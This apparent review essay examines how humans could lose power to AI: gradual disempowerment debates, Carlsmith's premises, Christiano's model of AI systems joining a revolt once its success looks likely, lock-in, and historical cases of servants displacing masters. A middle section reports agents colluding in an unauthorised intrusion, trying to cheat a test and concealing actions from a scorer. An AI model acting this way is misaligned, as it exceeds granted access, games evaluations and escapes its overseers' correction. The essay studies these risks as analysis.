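In *Shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes how conversations about the paper usually go. When he raises the loss of wages, people tell him the state will redistribute. When he says the state may lose interest in its citizens, they count on democratic values, and when he says values may drift, they look to the economy or the government. He finds each answer reasonable, but together they are circular. He has also met what he calls a flinch, in which clever people follow the argument up to a point and then turn to a more familiar danger.

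Some readers gave a more mundane explanation: people hear a short summary, find it unlikely and stop reading. Others asked for detailed stories of how particular institutions would fail, and the paper does offer more mechanisms than stories. Pointing to another system as a safeguard can avoid circular reasoning if that system would work even when nobody needed people. A constitution might qualify if the machines enforcing it reliably obeyed the courts, but the threat of a general strike would not.

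### Would voters and leaders keep control?

Citizens could presumably still vote against a government that neglected them, but an election changes who governs only if officials count the votes honestly, the loser leaves office and the police obey the winner. People do all of those jobs today. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters could then replace every minister and change little, because they would hold only formal authority.

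Kulveit uses the British king as a comparison. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can no longer spend them as he likes. A reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and later monarchs gave way with that in mind. This is a fair criticism of the example as a model of gradual loss, but the main point still holds, because a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that once went with it.

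*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but not that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they have strong reasons to keep control. If AI did what they wanted, each could have a truthful adviser, far cleverer than any human, that would warn them if their decisions were leading to disaster. They are few enough to make a deal and would meet often enough to punish anyone who broke it. The critique estimates that all humans losing power despite properly aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

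In reply, Kulveit asked whom the advisers would be loyal to. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic has become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that. He also thinks leaders control less than they seem to, since someone nominally in charge of a state or company often serves it more than they direct it. The critic asked why leaders wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

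Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that the argument fails if an aligned AI is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The critic thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger.

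A warning helps only if someone gives it and someone listens. The critique describes how both could fail. Customers may prefer an AI that flatters them, as the ratings from Claude's users suggest. Companies may not want to sell an AI that makes them look bad, and states may want one that justifies their rivalry. Even leaders who believed the warning would need to trust each other's AI. One country's AI could check another's only by inspecting its training, but the second country would fear that the inspector was a spy. However, an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and the habit may carry over to matters they can't check.

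Giving every citizen a personal AI would spread honest advice beyond the leaders. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by one of the paper's authors, supports the idea but predicts that companies and states will have better representatives of their own. Today a person who sues a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but they are human, and she might outwit them. If she had a cheap model and the company had the most expensive one, she would probably lose. Citizens' representatives might also struggle to act together because they would have different aims, whereas a company's many AI systems would share one. A reader suggested a public system in which each citizen would have an equally powerful representative and the representatives would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. That would remove the inequality between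 citizens, but it would need a government willing to run it fairly and to ban more powerful private rivals.

### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects many people to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

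Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control over technology. Within each country, people who depend on the AI industry or love their AI companions might form one bloc, and people who have lost jobs or feel that machines are running their lives might form another. Fear of advanced AI could change politics before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this kind of break a *social singularity*, and it might even prevent the technology from arriving.

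This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and won. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that decades of gradual loss might pass before a revolt broke out. A general strike would bring any country to a halt today, but it would do little to an economy that ran without workers. Jedlička's criticism is therefore weakest for the later years of the transition, which Kulveit and colleagues worry about most.

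### Proposed remedies

Alongside the signs of delegation that other researchers want to track, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of popular culture that people make, how complicated laws have become, and AI's share of national income, separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax AI revenue, partly to pay for human work in important fields. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the more reason people have to evade it, and a country that adopted such rules alone might fall behind less careful rivals.

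To give people more influence, they propose faster democratic procedures, AI delegates, better forecasting, and rules that keep laws and AI decisions understandable. They also call for research into how a society of people and machines could keep serving people, and admit that nobody has yet convincingly described such a society. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, identifies no good solution and calls all the known options horrible.

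*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a more specific form of redistribution, in which the state would give everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A sum of $300,000 earning 4% would return $12,000 a year. A government that wanted to take the investments away would have to break property laws that also protect the rich. Kulveit objects to the general idea because property rights depend on the state, and because it is hard to choose investments that will keep their value through a technological upheaval. The scheme would still make citizens harder to abandon than a yearly payment would, particularly if a country set it up while its government still needed their taxes and work.

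## Sudden seizure, and when a loss becomes permanent

An AI system seizes influence when it takes influence that nobody gave it. A bookkeeping program that pays suppliers has only the influence its owner delegated, however much money it handles. If it opens an account for itself and moves money there, it has seized some influence, even if the sums are small and the transfers take years. Seizure can therefore be gradual, though the cases that worry people most would be sudden. A coup by people using obedient AI is different, because humans would still hold the influence.

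AI systems could gain most of the world's influence through delegation, ownership and competition without breaking any rules. Seizure is different because people who noticed it would try to stop it, so it matters who would win.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for worrying about seizure into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was concerned with systems that beat the best humans at some task that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

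| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Estimate in 2021 | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress could slow down |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrow tools might do the same work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Training and testing might remove most power-seeking |
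| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would make people act first |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | People could contain the damage |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | The machines might create a good world |

These multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and the result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each premise.

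Companies now build and sell agents that make plans, so the premises about feasibility and incentives require much less guesswork than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 10%. But the other estimates would probably change too, since five years of experience also provide evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe.

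Multiplying many premises can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and six premises at 90% each give only 53%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. But the result could also be too high. Carlsmith suspected that such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

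The premise about safe versions requires a system to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. A bank clerk who would steal if she spent a week alone in the vault is safe enough if nobody ever leaves her there. But developers have to predict what situations a system will meet, and a clever system may behave differently once the stakes are real. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares its own claims with Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems can detect whether they are in training or in use.

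People may use a system they have reason to distrust if it is useful enough. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if that got them more of both. He expects that some people would use them anyway, particularly in a pandemic or a war, and that those who refused would fall behind. Boudry and Friederich's dog breeders could more easily refuse to breed from a dangerous dog, because they weren't giving up anything as valuable as a cure for cancer.

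Carlsmith thinks early accidents might persuade people to stop. Nuclear accidents helped to turn several countries against nuclear power, and scientists have mostly left human cloning alone. But he gives three reasons why such *warning shots* might not be enough. First, recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Punishing a system for lying, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. Second, more capable systems will give fewer warnings, because they can better predict when someone will catch them. Third, even if everyone understands the danger, some will accept it for profit or military advantage. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the danger in the 1980s, yet emissions continued to grow.

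A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would also fall far short of ending human power. An AI that wanted more computing power might need chip factories, which cost billions and are hard to hide. If it hacked into other systems, it would face the defences of the time, which would probably include other AI. Carlsmith points out, however, that humans could lose power without any single AI ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world.

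The last premise depends on what the AI systems would do with their power. Carlsmith doubts that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to want good things, as some people hope, because an AI built to lose at chess doesn't start wanting to win as it gets cleverer. Like Christiano, he leaves open that it might be right to share the future with some AI systems, but he wants people to choose this knowingly.

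### From useful systems to linked failures

Gradual transfer could make a sudden seizure easier. In *What failure looks like*, AI systems first gain influence by being useful, and society comes to depend on them. Eventually, society could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then trigger such a failure. A few systems respond badly to the shock, which puts others in situations unlike any in their training. Those systems fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

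Such a failure doesn't require any system to have bad aims. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Staff restarted many of the machines by hand, and most services returned within days. Recovery was possible because people still knew how to run the systems and nothing was resisting the repairs. Influence-seeking systems would have a reason to wait to act until recovery was impossible.

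In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains why many AI systems might turn on people at once. He imagines a world in which AI runs factories and investment firms, would fight any war, and does most of the monitoring of other AI. If one system misbehaves, the others stop or report it. He thinks that even in good futures, AI systems acting together could overpower humanity, so safety depends on their not wanting to.

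He compares the situation to a coup, which is foolish to join alone but may be safe to join once everyone else has. If an AI system would gain 1 from joining a successful revolt and lose 4 from joining a failed one, it should join only if the chance of success is above 80%. As long as people can easily correct any system, the chance is far lower than that, so all the systems behave well. A war that distracts people could raise the chance of success, and each system that joins raises it further for the rest.

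How far a revolt spreads can depend on tiny differences, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed for riots in 1978. In a group of 100 AI systems, suppose one would revolt unprompted, another would join after seeing one revolt, another after seeing two, and so on until all 100 had joined. In a second group, identical except that the system that needed to see one revolt now needs to see two, only the first system would revolt. An inspector who tested a sample of systems from each group beforehand would probably notice no difference.

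This argument assumes that the systems would all gain from a revolt. Systems with different aims might treat each other as a bigger threat than people, since the winners would still have to divide what they took. Copies of one model would have less reason to do so. Christiano himself put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and he expected that if the danger was real, researchers would first see clear signs of it in experiments.

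He also warns that correcting small offences could teach the wrong lesson. If developers penalise every system that damages its own server, the systems may learn either not to cause damage or to act only when nobody can penalise them afterwards.

Control could also disappear without any visible disaster. *What failure looks like* describes military leaders who give an order and find it ignored. Any response they attempt depends on the same automated institutions. They still have full formal authority, but they may have lost real authority years earlier without giving an order that would have revealed it. Reducing dependence on automation beforehand would help, but Christiano expects this to be expensive. People may not do it without a clear warning, such as a medium-sized failure, and they might never get one if they handle small failures well.

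### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began communicating with each other, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

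The incident shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale to take access nobody gave them. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the intrusion was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. The incident also supports Christiano's point about shared faults. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and once the intrusion was under way, over 90% of the agents in contact with each other joined it.

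The evidence that they had lasting aims is much weaker. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, but didn't have time to check the results closely. Nearly all wanted to find out how the test was scored, apparently so that they could cheat. That aim would normally end with the test. About a fifth also wanted to help other agents, and some gave up their own chance of passing to do it. This willingness to help is more troubling, because a group can pursue an aim for longer than any of its members can. However, the group was still mostly trying to beat the test. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

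In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that future agents could hide inside an AI company and gradually gain control of it. But she says these agents weren't pursuing a long-term plan, and that they concealed their actions to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. There is no agreed way to measure how close the world is to a takeover, so her "halfway" is best read as a judgement of how quickly the behaviour had worsened.

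OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its safeguards. One of its teams had already seen a smaller warning in late May, when it noticed signs of unauthorised communication, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July hadn't understood its significance. Carlsmith's concern that a warning may not produce a solution therefore applies even within a single company that has strong reasons to pay attention.

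### Three reasons a loss might last

People could regain influence after a seizure, just as they can take back a job they delegated. A loss becomes permanent if people can't do without the systems, can't overpower them, or no longer want to reverse the change. Any of these could produce *lock-in*, a state in which the values or actors in control can no longer be displaced.

Dependence can protect a system that can't defend itself. People could switch off a machine that made all the world's insulin, but diabetics would die before anyone had built a replacement. People may also be unable to overpower a system that is useless to them. Carlsmith mentions an AI with so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. In that case people might agree to share power with it, but he doubts such a deal would be stable, because the AI would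 have reason to keep seeking more power.

People may stop wanting to reverse the change because they find the new arrangement better. But their contentment is weak evidence of that if the AI systems shaped their wishes or if nobody remembers an alternative.

These problems need different remedies. Spare equipment and trained staff reduce dependence on an AI system, but they don't help if the system can stop people from using them. Physical control over power supplies and weapons might help in that case, but it doesn't help people whose opinions all come from the system they are supposed to judge.

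### What it would cost a city to change its mind

Suppose a city begins by using AI to forecast electricity demand while engineers run the grid. If the council becomes uneasy, it can cancel the contract and return to the old forecasts within days, though the city will waste a little fuel.

A few years later the AI runs the grid itself, balancing thousands of home batteries from second to second, and most of the engineers have left. The council can still go back to human operators, but it will need perhaps two years to train new engineers and may have to ration electricity on cold evenings until then.

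Next, the AI takes over payments and cash disappears. Switching it off would now stop wages, rents and bus fares on the same day. Shops would have food but no way to sell it. The grid also needs the payment system to buy fuel, and the payment system needs electricity, so the council can't safely abandon one without a plan for both. The council could print vouchers and run the old and new systems side by side for a year. The AI hasn't resisted anyone, but people might die if the council stopped relying on it without preparing first.

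Then the police begin to rely on the AI system. It decides which alarms are real, directs the drones and opens the station doors. If the mayor orders it to stand down and it refuses, she has to send officers who get their instructions through the same system. Taking back control would now require a fight, which the city might lose. The national army could help, unless it depends on similar systems.

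Suppose an AI has run a city for thirty years, and 85% of voters choose to keep it in a referendum. Electricity is reliable and there is little crime. The vote may be a free choice, which residents can revisit at the next election, if they can hear from critics and visit cities that are run differently. But it is much weaker evidence of what they would freely choose if the AI also selects their news. Anyone who wanted to reverse the AI's control would first have to persuade residents that they had lost something.

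Waiting for proof can be a mistake when the cost of abandoning an AI system keeps rising. Suppose a city's system would cost $5 million to abandon at first, and that this cost doubles every two years. There is a 10% chance that the system's aims will cost the city $100 million, and the city council will find out only after ten years. By then, abandoning the system will cost $160 million, so the council would be better off keeping it even if it turns out to be harmful.

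A reserve of trained staff and working equipment could keep the cost of going back at $5 million. This would save $95 million if the AI's aims turned out to be harmful, so at a 10% chance of harm the reserve is worth $9.5 million on average. It would cost $500,000 a year for ten years, or $5 million in total, so it is worth buying. But a council that put the chance of harm at 5% would value the reserve at only $4.75 million and would reasonably decline to pay for it.

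### Values that could last for millions of years

Even the longest-lasting human institutions have changed as their members died and newcomers reinterpreted the rules. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that machine intelligence could remove this source of change. Software doesn't have to age, and an institution could store a detailed description of its values, copy it exactly and build AI systems that pursued those values competently. The three researchers think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

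Copying can make information extremely durable. Suppose that a stored file has a one in a thousand chance of corruption each year. A single copy will last about a thousand years on average. Now keep seven copies, compare them every year and replace any that disagree with the majority. This fails only if at least four copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about

35 × (1/1000)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

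On average, the information would last for nearly 30 billion years.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If some event, such as sabotage or a flaw in the checking software, has a one in a million chance each year of corrupting every copy, the information will last about a million years however many copies there are. That is still far longer than any human institution has lasted, so such errors weaken the claim that lock-in could last trillions of years much more than the claim that it could far outlast anything in history.

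A stronger objection is that an institution that never changes its values must still defend itself against rivals that can change theirs. If acting on some of its values puts it at a disadvantage, it may have to give them up or lose. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that most of the world's powers support the institution from the start, a demanding condition. Rivals might also agree to preserve a division of power and jointly punish anyone who broke the agreement. This would lock in the agreement itself, though each party would need some way to check what the others' machines were doing.

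Unforeseen change can defeat an institution even if it has no rivals and keeps a perfect copy of its founding document. Thomas Betton, a London merchant who died in the 1720s, left money to ransom British captives held in Turkey and North Africa. By the nineteenth century there were hardly any captives left. Nobody had lost or misread his will, but the courts still had to decide what to do with the money, and in the 1840s they redirected it to schools. An AI institution could keep an early version of itself and ask it about each new case. That version might understand its founders better than any judge could, but it would be answering questions they had never considered, and small differences in its answers could add up over a million years.

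## Historical precedents: servants who displaced their masters

People have delegated armies, taxes and whole governments for thousands of years, and sometimes those they relied on ended up in charge. Four questions make such cases easier to compare: what the master delegated, what the servant came to control, how long the master kept formal authority after losing real authority, and what ended the arrangement.

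### The Frankish mayors of the palace

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the late fifth century. Its kings chose an official from the leading families, called the mayor of the palace, to run the royal household. Mayors governed for kings who were still children, and they came to lead armies and influence who received land and offices. In 687 the mayor Pippin of Herstal defeated a rival mayor and gained control of the king and the royal treasure. Pippin's son, Charles Martel, was so secure that after the king died in 737, Charles ruled without a king until his own death four years later.

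Charles's sons, Carloman and another Pippin, were less secure. As McKitterick (2009) recounts in *Kingship and the writing of history*, they took over as mayors in 741, and two years later Carloman put a Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. The historian Wood suggests that the family still thought it needed a Merovingian to legitimize its power and limit opposition from other nobles. Pippin took the crown in 751.

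Historians disagree about how long the Merovingian kings had been powerless when their dynasty ended in 751. Deanesly regarded Dagobert I, who died in 639, as the last who really ruled, which would mean that the dynasty kept the throne for 112 years after losing power. Wood finds several strong kings after Dagobert and dates the collapse of royal power to 719, which would shorten that period to 32 years.

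The traditional picture of feeble kings owes much to Einhard, who wrote a life of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He described kings who owned a single manor and travelled by ox cart, like peasants. Brittain (2025) points out that this account suited Charlemagne well, since he was descended from the mayors. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, warns that the earlier chronicles are no more reliable, and doubts their claim that the Pope approved the change of dynasty in 751.

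Einhard describes kings who became irrelevant by leaving the work to a capable servant, whereas Wood describes Chilperic II as a significant king until his allies lost a war against Charles Martel, who then got hold of him. For the comparison with AI, the mayors are therefore a weaker precedent for rulers slowly losing power through convenience than they first appear, and a better one for what a servant with an army can do in a civil war.

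### The Mamluks of Egypt

Mamluks were slaves whom Muslim rulers bought as boys and trained as soldiers. *Military Slaves* (Pipes, 2000) explains that owners preferred foreign boys of about twelve, who had no local ties and were young enough to form new loyalties. Training lasted five to eight years and was meant to build both skill and devotion to the master. In *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, Pipes contrasts these slaves with mercenaries, who kept the loyalties they arrived with and might turn on an employer if the plunder disappointed them.

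Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, had reason to doubt this system, because most of his mamluks had deserted him shortly before he came to power. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, finds it puzzling that he kept buying mamluks. Al-Salih imprisoned many commanders who had served his father and brother, and redistributed land revenues to his own mamluks. By 1241 they made up most of his senior officers, so they controlled much of the army and the income that supported it.

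The sultan died in November 1249, while fighting a French crusade. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and others close to him kept his death secret while they sent for his son, Turan Shah. The new sultan reached the army in February and announced that he would replace the people who had run his father's government. In May his father's mamluks killed him. Shajar al-Durr ruled for three months, then power passed to her new husband, the commander Aybak. A six-year-old from the old dynasty served as nominal ruler alongside Aybak, and for some time official documents carried both names. By about 1254 the boy was in prison. The dynasty had kept its formal authority for only about four years after losing real authority, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

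The mamluks turned on Turan Shah even though their training had at least partly worked. *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)* (Yosef, 2012) lists the principles that an earlier historian, David Ayalon, thought mamluks lived by, including loyalty to one's master and solidarity with the other mamluks who served him. Turan Shah had inherited his father's soldiers, but neither principle gave them much reason to obey him, and he had just threatened the jobs of the people around them.

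The mamluks took Egypt from their masters even though they could barely cooperate with one another. In Lev's account, they were small groups of rootless soldiers who changed sides often, rather than a united corps with a plan. Lev also argues that the main chronicler, Ibn Wasil, exaggerated their part in defeating the French to present them as the old sultan's true heirs. Aybak had one of their leaders killed in 1254, Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257, and the next two changes of ruler were also violent.

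Buying an army from abroad spared a ruler from bargaining with his own nobles, but it may also have left him with fewer allies who had a stake in his survival. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) found that Christian kings and Muslim sultans reigned for similar periods in the eighth century, but that kings later reigned longer. They link the difference to the limits that feudal nobles placed on kings. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

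### The Japanese shoguns

A shogun was a military commander appointed by the Japanese emperor. After a civil war in the 1180s, the imperial court in Kyoto allowed the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo to place his own men in the provinces as constables and land stewards, and in 1192 it made him shogun. The court had delegated policing but kept many of its other powers. The historian Jeffrey Mass argued that the court and the shoguns shared the government of Japan for generations.

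In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to destroy the shogunate and lost within weeks. The victors exiled him, seized about 3,000 estates from his supporters and gained a decisive say in who became emperor. By then the shoguns had lost power to servants of their own. The Hōjō family governed as regents for shoguns who were often children, so an order might come from a regent acting for a shogun who in theory acted for the emperor.

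One emperor, Go-Daigo, did take power back in 1333 by overthrowing the regents with the help of warriors who had deserted them, but he had no comparable army of his own. One of those warriors, Ashikaga Takauji, drove him out of Kyoto in 1336 and founded a new line of shoguns.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, issued regulations that required the emperor to devote himself to learning, and they controlled his income. He still appointed each shogun, but this right gave him little power until the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand trade. The shogunate, seeking wider support, asked the emperor to approve a commercial treaty in 1858, and he refused. Its enemies could now oppose it in his name. Samurai from two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew it in 1868 and announced that they had restored imperial rule.

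Japan's emperors had kept their formal authority for nearly 650 years after losing real authority, counting from Go-Toba's defeat. But the restored emperor was fifteen years old, and the men who had won the war made most of the decisions. People can use a master's formal right to rule to overthrow the servant who displaced him, without returning power to the master.

### The East India Company in Bengal

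The East India Company was an English business that traded in Bengal with the permission of its rulers. In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, and defeated the ruler at Plassey. The Company then put Mir Jafar on the throne, replaced him in 1760 and restored him in 1763. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, whose forces the Company had also defeated, granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

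Formally, the emperor had delegated tax collection to the Company, but the Company had won that position in battle, so the case is partly one of conquest by outsiders. It is relevant because the Company used the tax revenue to pay soldiers, who then secured more taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

The Company had far less reason than a local ruler to care whether Bengal did well. It kept collecting taxes throughout the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed between one and ten million people, depending on the estimate.

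The East India Company stopped paying the Mughal emperor in the 1770s but kept issuing coins in a Mughal emperor's name until 1835. When Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, they made the last emperor, Bahadur Shah, their figurehead. The British defeated them and exiled him in 1858, 93 years after an earlier emperor had granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal.

### How Parliament regained control of the Company

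The Company's masters in Britain also nearly lost control of it. A letter from London took about six months to reach Bengal, and the Company's employees used the delay to get rich. Clive alone received £234,000 from Mir Jafar. Some of these men came home and bought seats in Parliament, where many sitting members owned Company shares.

Parliament's great advantage was that the Company's privileges expired unless Parliament renewed them. The Company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, and in return the directors had to show ministers their letters from India about taxes and war. A more ambitious reform failed in 1783 and brought down the government that had proposed it. The following year, Parliament created a Board of Control that could read the Company's dispatches and change its orders on Indian government. When Parliament renewed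 the Company's privileges in 1813, it ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, and at the 1833 renewal it ended the Company's remaining trade. After the rebellion, Parliament took over the government of India completely.

According to a comment under *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a principal who could see perfectly whether an agent was working could simply use a contract that punished shirking. The letters mattered because they gave the Board some of this visibility. Its view was far from complete, because employees in India wrote the letters, but it could compare one letter with another. The directors it dealt with also lived in London, where British courts could reach them and the Company's army could not protect them.

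Parliament took 85 years from its first act to recover control. Bengal's taxpayers gained little, because they had no vote in Parliament and control passed from one set of foreigners to another.

### The end of the janissaries

The janissaries were the infantry of the Ottoman sultans. They began as slave soldiers whom officials took as boys from Christian families, but by the seventeenth century many were free-born men with trades and families in Istanbul. They used their weapons, numbers and allies in the city to protect their privileges. In 1622 rebels deposed and killed Osman II, who had reportedly planned to replace the janissaries. Selim III built a separate modern army in the 1790s, and the janissaries and their allies forced him from the throne in 1807.

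Mahmud II became sultan the next year and waited eighteen years to act. He promoted officers who would support him, won over the leading religious scholars and built up the artillery, which he paid well. In June 1826 he announced a new kind of drill. The janissaries revolted, as he probably expected, and his artillery shelled their barracks. Thousands died, and the corps ceased to exist. Muhammad Ali had similarly massacred Egypt's surviving mamluks in 1811.

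The sultans had kept their formal authority during this long dependence. They recovered real authority because Mahmud found a second armed force and prepared it while the first was still useful. But the empire suffered badly, since Russia attacked in 1828, before he had built a proper replacement for the janissaries, and won. Not everyone gained from his success, either. The historian Baki Tezcan has argued that the janissaries acted as a check on the sultans, so destroying them also freed Mahmud from people who might have restrained him.

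### Officials and soldiers who obey

Most governments today depend on people who know more than their ministers do and could easily overpower them. The sociologist Max Weber compared a minister facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Officials often use their expertise to delay a policy they dislike or choose which options a minister sees. But they rarely refuse a clear order, and they leave their ministers in place.

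Armies are a harder test because they have weapons. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces fighting in Korea and had publicly challenged his policy. Most Americans preferred the general, but MacArthur still gave up his command at once. He went home to parades and spent months criticising the president.

Part of the explanation is habit and belief, since officers learn from the start of their careers that elected leaders decide. Another part is that no single servant controls everything. Generals need money that the legislature grants, and pay and promotion depend on offices they don't run. From 1689 the British Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, and the American constitution still forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at once. Under these rules, as under the Company's charter,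 the servant must periodically seek renewal.

In these cases, legal title alone did little to protect a master. Masters kept or regained control when they could withhold something the servant needed or call on someone else for help. Parliament could withhold a charter, and Mahmud could call on his gunners. The emperors of Japan had only their title to offer, so they had to wait until other people found it useful.

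### Owners and managers

Shareholders face a peaceful version of the same problem. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means tried to establish who could choose the directors of each of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which together held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
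|---|---|---|
| Its managers | 44% | 58% |
| People using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of a large minority of shares | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of most or nearly all shares | 11% | 6% |

At the telephone company AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the stock. Shareholders could vote for directors, but managers chose the candidates and sent out the forms that absent shareholders used to hand over their votes. A shareholder who disliked the candidates would have had to persuade hundreds of thousands of other shareholders to support different ones.

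These figures probably overstate what Berle and Means knew. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin noted in 1974 that they had firm evidence for only about half of the companies in the top row. The pattern is also less common elsewhere. Rafael La Porta and colleagues (1999) found that most of the large companies they studied in 27 rich economies had a controlling owner, often a family or a state.

Managers who escape their owners' control don't necessarily enrich themselves at the owners' expense. George Stigler and Claire Friedland (1983) found no sign in data from the 1930s that manager-controlled companies earned less or paid their executives more. Later studies found moderate losses. When American states made hostile takeovers harder in the 1980s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that protected managers paid higher wages and opened and closed fewer factories, and that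 their companies became less productive. These managers seemed to prefer a quiet life to building larger companies. Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein (2005) calculated that pay for the top five executives at American public companies rose from about 5% of the companies' total profits in the mid-1990s to about 10% in the early 2000s.

Shareholders have several ways to limit such losses. Auditors check the accounts, and courts can punish fraud. Boards pay managers partly in shares so that managers gain when the owners do. If managers run a company badly, its shares become cheap, and an outsider can buy enough of them to sack the managers. Such a takeover resembles what happened in Japan, because the buyer gains power by collecting votes that scattered owners never used effectively.

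Each method can also go wrong. Paying managers in share options, for example, gave them a reason to falsely date the options to days when the share price was low. Randall Heron and Erik Lie estimated that 29% of the companies they studied had manipulated top executives' options at some point between 1996 and 2005.

The corporate evidence supports Hanson's view that agents usually take a limited share, but it is less informative about who decides what companies do, which was Berle and Means's concern.

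### Famous failures and forgotten successes

People are more likely to remember a steward who took the throne than one who kept honest accounts. Suppose masters delegate power 10,000 times and the servant displaces the master in 1% of cases. If historians write about half of those 100 betrayals but only one in 200 of the faithful servants, they will have about 50 stories of each kind. A reader who relied on these stories would conclude that betrayal was as likely as loyalty.

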